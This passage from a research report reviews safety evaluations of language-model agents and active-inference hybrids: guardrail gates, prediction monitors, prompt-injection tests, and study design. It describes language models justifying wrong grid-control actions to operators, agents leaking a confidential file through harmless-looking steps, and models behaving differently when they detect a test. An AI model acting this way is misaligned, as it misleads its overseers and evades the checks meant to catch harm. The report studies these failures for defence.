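Here the gate clearly helped only Gemini. GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 5.5 points in the advice setting. It never asked for advice in these tasks, so the predictions can't have caused the drop. Perhaps being offered a prediction tool changed its behaviour. If not, scores vary by that much from run to run, and most of the differences in this table could be noise.

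Using a different predictor did not make the gate more effective either. With Qwen still acting, the gate's gain was 2.7 points with predictions from Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 points with predictions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 points when Qwen checked its own actions.

### What the predictors missed

Zhao and colleagues also scored seven models' predictions against recorded runs. Some models had good overall accuracy but missed many risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky and a predictor flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it is 92 per cent accurate but has a recall of 20 per cent. Recall therefore matters when choosing a model for a hybrid, because the risky actions it misses are the ones that lead to accidents.

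Predictions were also worse for risks further ahead. The tests covered risks up to six actions away in the digital tasks and three in the household ones. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though it did not always decline steadily.

This result may understate how well hybrids would predict consequences. The predictors had to guess both the agent's next action and its consequences, and the researchers scored these guesses against what the agent actually did. An active inference agent predicts the results of a plan it has specified itself, so it has less to guess. It would still have to predict how other people and programs respond.

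A model can get better at predicting consequences while getting worse at recognising danger. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate phones and compares several models. One, which other researchers had trained to predict the next screen, answered 71.4 per cent of questions about that screen correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for the model it was built from. But it was worse at identifying unsafe runs, scoring 0.594 against 0.667 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A model that Yu and colleagues trained on both tasks did better than either, scoring 76.2 per cent on the questions and 0.723 on identifying unsafe runs.

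A numerical hybrid might handle this problem better because it uses C for the second job, but C can't penalise a danger that is missing from the predicted outcomes.

### Wrong predictions can still raise the safety score

If a gate works by foreseeing harm, spoiling its predictions should make it less effective. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the digital tasks by tampering with the predictor's output. In four versions they deleted the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with filler or an irrelevant remark. In a fifth they reversed the risk judgement, so that the gate tended to block actions predicted to be safe and let through those predicted to be dangerous. Some of the results for Qwen were:

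| What the gate and agent received | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| An irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A reversed risk judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The reversed predictions produced the highest adherence because the agent was constantly blocked and had few chances to break a rule. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored 100 for adherence but completed only 4.7 per cent of its work. A higher safety score is therefore evidence of foresight only if the agent still gets its work done.

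All four versions that altered only the explanation left the risk judgement intact, so the gate could still block the right actions. They therefore show only that Qwen could stay within the rules without a sensible explanation, and do not show that the prediction was useless. The explanation probably helped Qwen find an acceptable alternative, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it. Gemini appears to have depended more on explanations, because deleting them, garbling them or replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered both its adherence to the rules and its completion.

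A hybrid could also become safer by accident. The laboratory assistant chose its fast plan because it wrongly estimated the risk of a spill at 0.1 per cent. If a programming error swapped the predictions for its two plans, it would choose the careful plan and spill less, even though its predictions would be no more accurate.

### Safe steps that add up to an unsafe course

Zhao and colleagues then ran each candidate action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and gave the gate the observed result instead of a prediction. Gemini's adherence rose from 72.2 with predictions to 82.4, and its completion rose slightly. This is good evidence that more accurate predictions can help. But adherence for Qwen and GLM hardly changed, and all three models still broke rules.

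A trial of an action shows only its immediate effects. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document. A check on the last step would catch the leak only if it considered what the folder now contained.

In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) call a state "critical" if nothing has gone wrong yet but at least one possible action would lead to disaster. A check that looks one step ahead will approve a move into such a state, and safety then depends on every later check being right. An active inference agent scores whole plans, so it could reject the move if its plans are long enough to include the disaster.

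A checker can also rate the same action differently without a good reason. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though its output stated that the strip was still live. The agent then poured the water, which failed the safety check.

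The danger was the same both times. A hybrid that held the belief "live strip next to the mug" and used fixed probabilities for the effects of pouring in that state would have given the pour the same score each time. If it got new probabilities from the language model for each decision, it could make the same mistake as the gate.

### Results in favour of looking ahead

Other groups report much larger benefits. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, then compare both with written policies. If the model found a problem, it advised the agent how to change the action and the plan. On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety test for agents that operate computers, compliance with the policies rose from 87 to 99 per cent and task success from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, where web pages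 contain malicious instructions, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and task success from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent.

These agents became both safer and more useful, but long-range foresight may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues classify every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, so recognising a malicious instruction might have been enough. The agents may also have improved because the predictor, Qwen3-Max, gave the older GPT-4o, which was acting, some advice on how to do the task. When a small model trained for the job replaced Qwen3-Max on OS-Harm, compliance was still 94 per cent, but success was only 23 per cent, barely higher than without a guardrail.

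Long-term prediction had a small effect. Of the 100 tasks taken from OS-Harm, 44 carried long-term risks. Agents complied with policy in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with one. A general safety prompt also produced compliance in all 44, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper reports a 35 per cent success rate with the guardrail, which is the same as its figure for all 100 tasks. Its other numbers imply 11 successes in 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail. When only the long-term forecast was removed, agents again complied in 41 tasks and succeeded in 10.

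SafeMCP instead removes risky tools before the agent chooses. For example, an agent trying to open a network connection might disable the firewall, but if the tool for doing so is missing, it may configure a single port instead. A second check can still block an action. On ToolEmu, a test of accidental harm, the safety score with GPT-4o rose from 0.42 to 0.99, while usefulness fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. On another test, leaving out the stage that trains SafeMCP to predict its environment raised the score for carrying out harmful requests from 0.19 to 0.26 and lowered the score for harmless ones from 0.69 to 0.66. Removing a tool resembles deleting plans from an active inference agent's list, and it doesn't rely on the agent heeding a warning.

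*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a prediction's content can matter. The researchers trained a model to write a summary predicting how a run would continue, then use it to judge the run's safety. Across three sets of tasks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded at an average rate of 7.2 per cent. The rate rose to 12.3 per cent when the model skipped the summary, and fell to 5.2 per cent when the researchers supplied a summary of what actually happened next.

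One would expect that order if the model used the forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the model had learned from inputs that included a summary, and might do worse without one for that reason alone. A summary of the real future also nearly reveals the answer. But the test changed the information while keeping the agent and tasks the same, which a simple before-and-after comparison does not do.

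### The cost of looking ahead

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the gate increased average token use per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3, and per household task from 45,000 to 141,000, a factor of 3.2. SafePred nearly doubled token use and raised the average time per task from 79 to 233 seconds. SeerGuard added about 1.7 seconds per action, but the average phone task with Qwen took slightly less time because the guardrail ended some tasks early.

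A hybrid could need more predictions because it has to compare plans. Comparing four plans of three actions each would take up to 12 predictions before the first action, whereas a gate that approves the agent's first proposal needs only one.

DreamGuard avoids most of this delay by using a small recurrent network that updates a compact summary of the run at each step. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, a test in which risks build up gradually, DreamGuard caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7 per cent of safe ones. Lin and colleagues found that SafePred caught 37.0 per cent, with false alarms on 44.4 per cent. However, DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same test, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Predicting the next state seems to help, because false alarms on a different test rose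 from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent when the researchers removed that step.

Of these systems, DreamGuard comes closest to maintaining a belief state. However, its summary is a list of unlabeled numbers, so a hybrid that adopted it would become faster but lose its inspectable beliefs.

### A matching experiment on a hybrid

To find out whether active inference adds anything, researchers would need to give every agent the same language model, tasks, tools, safety rules and candidate plans, including plans to wait or to ask a person. They should also give every agent the same token budget, so if a hybrid uses six times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, the ordinary agent should be allowed that many too. They could then vary one thing at a time.

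| What varies | Versions to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | The model decides; a gate can veto; a program minimises expected free energy | Whether scoring plans works better than vetoing actions |
| The score | Complete; without information gain; with a list of rules in place of C | Which part is responsible for any benefit |
| Memory | Beliefs carried forward; beliefs rebuilt from the history at each step | Whether a lasting belief state prevents lapses like the one with the kettle |
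| Predictions | Observed in a sandbox; the model's own; swapped between plans; reversed | Whether the benefit depends on the predictions being right |
| Blocking | Based on predictions; equally frequent but random | Whether obstruction alone explains the benefit |

Researchers should tamper with the probabilities the program uses as well as the explanations. Some tasks should become dangerous only through a sequence of steps that look harmless, and each of these tasks should have a nearly identical safe version to test for needless caution. Researchers should compare safety at similar rates of task completion and repeat each condition enough times to distinguish a real effect from the differences of several points that appeared without any predictions.

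In a numerical hybrid, large enough changes to the predictions will change the agent's choice, so the experiment would mainly show whether the language model's own predictions are close enough to the sandbox results to make the agent safer. In an all-language hybrid, the agent might make the same choices even after its predictions are swapped, which would mean that the written predictions were not guiding its choices.

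## Hybrids that have been built and what was measured

Since 2024, several groups have built hybrids and reported results, mostly on efficiency or quality, such as whether an agent asks fewer questions or holds a better conversation. These gains show that a hybrid may be useful, but they don't show that it is safe, because an agent can also become more efficient at pursuing a bad goal.

The table compares five systems. PUMA comes from *Know You Before You Speak*, F-Explorer from *Free-Energy-Driven LLM Agent for Modeling Information Exploration in Web Media*, and the grid controller from *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. Dutta and colleagues built the clarification agent, and Prakki built the research assistant.

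| System | Language model's job | Active inference's job | Test and comparison | Result | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification agent | Writes a product description | Picks questions to ask first | 24 tasks, against asking nothing | 9 passed, against 1 | None |
| F-Explorer | Represents a web user's beliefs | Predicts the user's choices | Recorded browsing, against an earlier model | Closer fit to what people did | None |
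| PUMA | Runs every step through prompts | Supplies the scheme for choosing a counselling move | Simulated clients, against five other counsellors | 76% reached the target stage, against 52% for the best rival | None among the main results |
| Research assistant | Does the research and grades it | Picks prompts and searches | One system, no comparison | Searched first, then tested prompts | None |
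| Grid controller | Explains each action | Adjusts electricity generation | 20 wrong actions for each of three models | Models justified 80–95% of them | Whether explanations reveal wrong actions |

### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent that tracks its uncertainty should ask questions that reduce it. Dutta and colleagues tested how well language models do this with a version of Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden item from a table of 25 to 300 by asking about one property at a time. Every answer is truthful and rules out a known set of items, so the researchers could measure the remaining uncertainty exactly. With 100 equally likely items, the uncertainty starts at 6.6 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the items evenly removes 1 bit, and one that splits them 90 to 10 removes 0.47 bits on average.

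Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, narrowed the list steadily but used more questions than the best possible strategy. No hybrid was tested, so the result shows room for improvement but not that active inference would provide it. With flat preferences, an agent that minimises expected free energy one step ahead picks the question with the largest immediate information gain, which is not always the best way to start a game. The researchers also switched off the models' tools. A model that could write a few lines of code to track the list would be a fairer comparison for a hybrid.

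In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues put a program around a language model. The model had to write product descriptions for a simulated user whose preferred tone, length and format were hidden, with two equally likely options for each. The program could first ask about these preferences. The first question counted as 24 tokens, the second as 48 and the third as 72. The program chose the question with the most uncertainty per token, weighted by importance, and stopped when no question had enough. An automatic checker then tested the format, the length and whether three required phrases were present.

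On 24 tasks not used for tuning, 9 descriptions passed when the program asked questions, compared with 1 when it didn't. Asking questions raised token use from about 112 to 219 per task.

That is a large gain, but a fixed script would have done just as well, because each task started with the same beliefs and prices and the program therefore asked the same questions every time. The researchers had also given tone the lowest weight, which suited a checker that ignored tone.

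If the program measured uncertainty in bits, the published settings made it ask about format and length and then stop. It therefore had all the information about the user that the checker would test. Even so, 15 of the 24 descriptions failed because of how they were written, which the outer loop did not control.

A third experiment used active inference to find the best of six instructions for answering science questions, over at most 400 trials. The expected-free-energy rule was among the rules that often learned the most in the early trials. It combined information with expected accuracy using a weight that fell over time. The researchers chose the schedule for that weight, so this version did need someone to set the balance between learning and acting.

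#### When information is not worth having

An agent that values information for its own sake may ask for things it has no use for. Dutta and colleagues give a rule that avoids this. Let $R(q)$ be the expected loss from the best decision available under belief $q$, and let $q_o$ be the belief after answer $o$. The agent should ask only if

$$R(q) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[R(q_o)\big] > \lambda c$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking and λ is the weight on that cost. Suppose a booking assistant would choose the same train whatever the customer's age. If two age groups are equally likely, asking about age yields 0.69 nats of information, but the answer can't change the booking. The left side is then zero and the assistant doesn't ask. An assistant that looked only at information gain would ask whenever the question was cheap enough.

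Dutta and colleagues warn that efficient questioning could help someone profile users or extract sensitive details. They recommend consent, audits and limits on follow-up questions, but did not test these protections. The loss rule would help prevent questions that don't serve the agent's task, but not questions about private information that the task benefits from.

### Modelling people

PUMA counsels people about changing their behaviour. It treats the client's hidden state as one of three stages: not yet considering a change, considering one, or preparing for one. Prompted language-model modules estimate that state, predict how the client will respond to each possible move, and choose a move using a version of expected free energy. PUMA is a working system fairly close to Wen's all-language design, although it uses a fixed set of states.

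The researchers tested PUMA on simulated clients, using two small open-weight models. With Qwen3-8B, 75.9 per cent of clients reached the preparation stage, compared with 52 per cent for the best rival counsellor. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83 and 59 per cent. PUMA's conversations were also slightly shorter.

The most useful comparison kept the language model and removed parts of the loop. The percentages fit a sample of 29 clients, so 22 reached preparation with the full system and 18 (62.1 per cent) did without expected free energy. Removing the belief estimate also gave 18, as did keeping the predictions out of the planning step. With neither planning nor predictions, 16 clients reached preparation, about the same as with the best rival. These results are consistent with every part helping, but a difference of four clients out of 29 could easily be due to chance.

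PUMA's beliefs are also less accurate than its results might suggest. On 427 recorded turns, its estimate of the client's state was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for a single long prompt. The beliefs are labelled and easy for a supervisor to understand, but they were wrong on nearly a third of turns.

A language model also rated the quality of the counselling, giving PUMA an average of 4.37 and human counsellors 3.85. It came from the same Qwen family as one of the models it was rating, so this comparison needs human raters.

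A safety test would measure other things, such as whether the agent pushed people too hard or missed signs of a crisis. PUMA chooses its words for their effect on a person's state of mind. That's welcome if the person wants to stop smoking, but the same method could steer customers towards buying if the preference distribution favoured purchases. Testers would need to count the people the agent influenced in ways they didn't want.

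F-Explorer also models a person's beliefs, but to predict what the person will do. Its developers compared it with a reproduction of an earlier model, WEB-FEP, on records of people exploring a simulated social network. They tried 840 settings for each model. F-Explorer predicted people's actions better, and the beliefs it modeled corresponded more closely to the opinions people had reported at the start. The two models matched people's opinions at the end about equally well.

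This is an outside check on a readable belief, which makes it more relevant to oversight than most efficiency results. However, the developers want the model to reproduce people's false beliefs as well as their true ones, so a higher score means that F-Explorer resembles its users more closely. A hybrid that relied on accurate beliefs about the world would need a different test.

### Preferences that anyone can read

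Prakki reports that the research assistant mostly ran searches for about the first 40 steps and then mostly tested prompts. Prakki interprets this as a move from exploring to using what the agent had learned. The experiment included no comparison with a fixed prompt or a random choice, so it can't show whether the research improved. GPT-4o-mini supplied the quality grades, so the agent may also have learned what that model grades highly.

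An explicit preference can have no effect on an agent's choices. In Prakki's assistant, by far the largest numbers in the preference table, C, concern the level of information. But the B table for that level allows only one action, so the agent predicts the same level whichever prompt or search it considers. The preference therefore adds the same amount to every plan's score and can't influence the choice.

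An inspector who read only C would wrongly expect the agent to put detailed information first. This error is easy to find in a numerical hybrid, because an engineer can change a preference and see whether the ranking of plans changes. An inspector could similarly change a sentence in an all-language hybrid, but would have to repeat the test many times because the model's answers may vary for unrelated reasons.

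A patent from the company VERSES, *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025), describes another way to give an agent its instructions. Software, possibly a language model, translates ordinary language into lists of numbers, which the system attaches to entries in a knowledge graph, a structured map of objects and their relationships. Active inference software then uses the graph to score policies for a physical or virtual device. The thirteen inventors include Karl Friston and Mahault Albarracin, whose arguments for active inference appear earlier in this report.

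This design is numerical, and it sensibly lets the language model translate the instruction without choosing the action. But a patent is not evidence that a design works. The translation is the obvious thing to test. If a gardener wrote "water the plants unless someone is working there" and the software lost the exception, the agent would score its plans correctly but water the plants while someone was working there.

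### Language models as sensors and reviewers

Some systems attach a language model to a Bayesian program without using expected free energy. Jain and Krishnamurthy built one in which the language model condenses text into a few readings, and studied what happens when several such agents act in turn. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agents eventually all take the same action regardless of their own observations, even if they share a limited number of those observations.

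Suppose each agent in a greenhouse gets its own soil reading, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The first two agents read "dry" and water the plants. A third agent that can see their actions starts with odds of 16 to 1 that the soil is dry. Even if its own reading is "moist", the odds are still 4 to 1, so it waters too. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing new from the third agent's action, and a hundred agents could end up agreeing based on only two readings.

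Agents copying one another is a problem for Wen's idea that parallel agents could verify important decisions. It arises even when the agents' errors are independent, so using different language models wouldn't fix it. A better protection is to have each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers. Jain and Krishnamurthy instead design ways to delay the copying.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) also uses a language model as a source of evidence and leaves decisions to other parts of the system. The model reads an observation and estimates the probability of each hidden state, and the program uses these probabilities in place of the missing likelihoods. This can count the same knowledge twice. Suppose the soil is dry on 90 per cent of days and a gardener's note contains no useful information. The model might reasonably give a 90 per cent probability of dry soil based on the climate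 alone. If the program combines this with its own prior of 90 per cent, its probability of dry soil rises to 98.8 per cent without any new evidence. The method includes a setting that reduces the influence of the model's answers, which should make this error smaller.

An insomnia adviser uses active inference more loosely. One prompted language model answers a patient's question, and another reviews and adjusts the answer. The answers are based mainly on validated medical information. Specialists rated answers to 100 questions without knowing who had written them, and often preferred the adviser's answers to appropriate ones written by experienced therapists.

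This is better evidence of safety than a saving in tokens, because accurate advice is part of keeping patients safe. But the rating covers the whole system, so it can't show how much of the result came from active inference rather than the medical sources or the second model's review. A blind rating of single answers also doesn't test what happens over a long course of treatment.

### Explanations of wrong actions

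The grid controller shows how a readable agent can still mislead its operator. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, an active inference program tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. It keeps an explicit belief about the level, trend and volatility of demand. It reduced the average forecasting error from 2,613 megawatts to 403. At each step, a language model explains the program's action in one sentence, much the same role that Albarracin and colleagues proposed.

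The researchers selected 20 wrong actions for each of three language models to explain. They counted an action as wrong if it moved generation against the next change in demand and the program's own planner had rated a move the other way as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The explanations generally quoted the correct numbers but went wrong by presenting a bad action as careful, economical or sensible given the forecast.

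The request partly caused this, because asking why the agent had chosen the action suggests that there was a good reason. The request also instructed the model to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. The model was not given the expected free energy of any plan, although the program had already calculated that another action was better.

A simple remedy, which needs no language model, would be to show the operator the scores of the chosen action and the best alternative. The researchers suggest asking the language model to judge whether the action was justified or to compare it with the alternative, but they did not test either change.

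The percentages deserve little weight. With 20 cases, a measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 58 to 92 per cent. The cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers had no adequate record of how they had picked them. They also settled the exact definition of a wrong action after running the experiment. No human operators took part, so nobody knows how many people the explanations would have misled.

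The researchers also put a deliberate fault in the sensor data, and none of 30 explanations mentioned it. They tried only one size of fault and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. In both cases, an engineer could have read the program's actual belief, but an operator who relied on the language model's summary would not have seen it.

### Wen's tests for a puzzle-solving agent

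Wen proposes testing hybrids on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Wen also wants to measure how agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints under pressure to perform, and how human-like their reasoning is. Wen calls the work conceptual and leaves the experiments to later research.

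An agent interested only in solving the puzzle could easily pass the feedback test, because most corrections help it reach the answer. Testers should therefore include corrections that hinder the agent, such as forbidding a shortcut that would solve the puzzle or stopping the run one step before the end. If an agent accepted 95 per cent of helpful corrections but only 40 per cent of those that hindered it, the low second figure would not be visible in an overall average.

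Measuring preference drift requires tracking both an agent's written constraints and its behaviour, because the behaviour could change while the constraints stay the same. If a constraint limits the agent to 20 attempts per puzzle, testers could compare its wording over time and count how often the agent exceeds the limit. If violations rose while the wording stayed the same, that would mean the constraint no longer controlled the agent's behaviour.

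The score for human-like reasoning is the weakest proposal. Explanations of the grid controller's mistakes might score well because they were fluent and sounded like a human analyst's. A better test would show people the agent's reasoning and ask them to predict its next action, or change one written belief and check whether the action changes as it should.

ARC answers are easy to check, and it is practical to run many trials. But a wrong answer does no harm and the agent can always start again, so the puzzles could test whether a constraint keeps its influence, but not whether the agent recognises danger or takes care with actions it can't undo. Wen also invites comparisons with reinforcement learning on shared safety measures. For a hybrid, a comparison with the same language model without active inference would be at least as important.

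### What evidence at scale would require

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) shows a good way to make that comparison, although its system doesn't use active inference. The researchers kept the language model fixed and changed only the information it could get from a world model. In one version, the agent could ask about the current belief but couldn't simulate future actions. The full world model improved success and efficiency over the basic agent on household and grid tasks. A study of hybrids could use the same method but measure harm, unnecessary refusals and responses to correction.

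The language models would also have to be capable enough to cause harm. PUMA used models with about eight billion parameters, and the grid experiment used models that newer ones have long since overtaken. A weak model may cause no harm simply because it can't carry out a harmful plan, while a stronger one might carry it out or find a way around a restriction.

A hybrid's developers should have to show whether a reassuring result comes from the design or from the language model's limited abilities. If an agent behaves well only because it can't do much, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave with the next language model.

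Tasks also need to be long, because a small risk in each decision adds up, as with the laboratory assistant's 100 assays. PUMA's conversations averaged about 12 turns. During a long task, beliefs can also become outdated and constraints can lose their influence, so the error rate itself may rise.

Detecting rare failures requires many more runs than any of these experiments used. If the ordinary agent causes harm in 2 per cent of runs and a hybrid in 1 per cent, researchers would need roughly 2,300 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even 300 runs without an accident would be compatible with a true accident rate of about 1 per cent. Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by concentrating on difficult situations, but the resulting rates won't apply directly to ordinary use.

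Some of those situations should come from testers who know how the hybrid works and are trying to make it fail. They should be able to supply misleading documents, unreliable observations and conflicting instructions. They should also target the route from text to beliefs and preferences, which the hybrid adds to its language model's existing weaknesses. Both agents should face equally determined testers, because reusing attacks developed against the ordinary agent could make the hybrid look safer than it is.

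A language model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, even with a large sample. Testers can make the setting more realistic, check whether such clues change the model's behaviour, and monitor the system after release.

A numerical hybrid might be easier to test without its language model detecting the test. If the program queries the model only for how likely a note is when the soil is dry, the query can be identical in a test and in a working greenhouse, so the model has few clues to tell them apart. An all-language agent has many more clues because it reads the instructions, the history and the possible consequences. But narrow queries don't prevent detection if the note itself looks artificial, and an agent that handles complicated work may need the same context that reveals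 the test.
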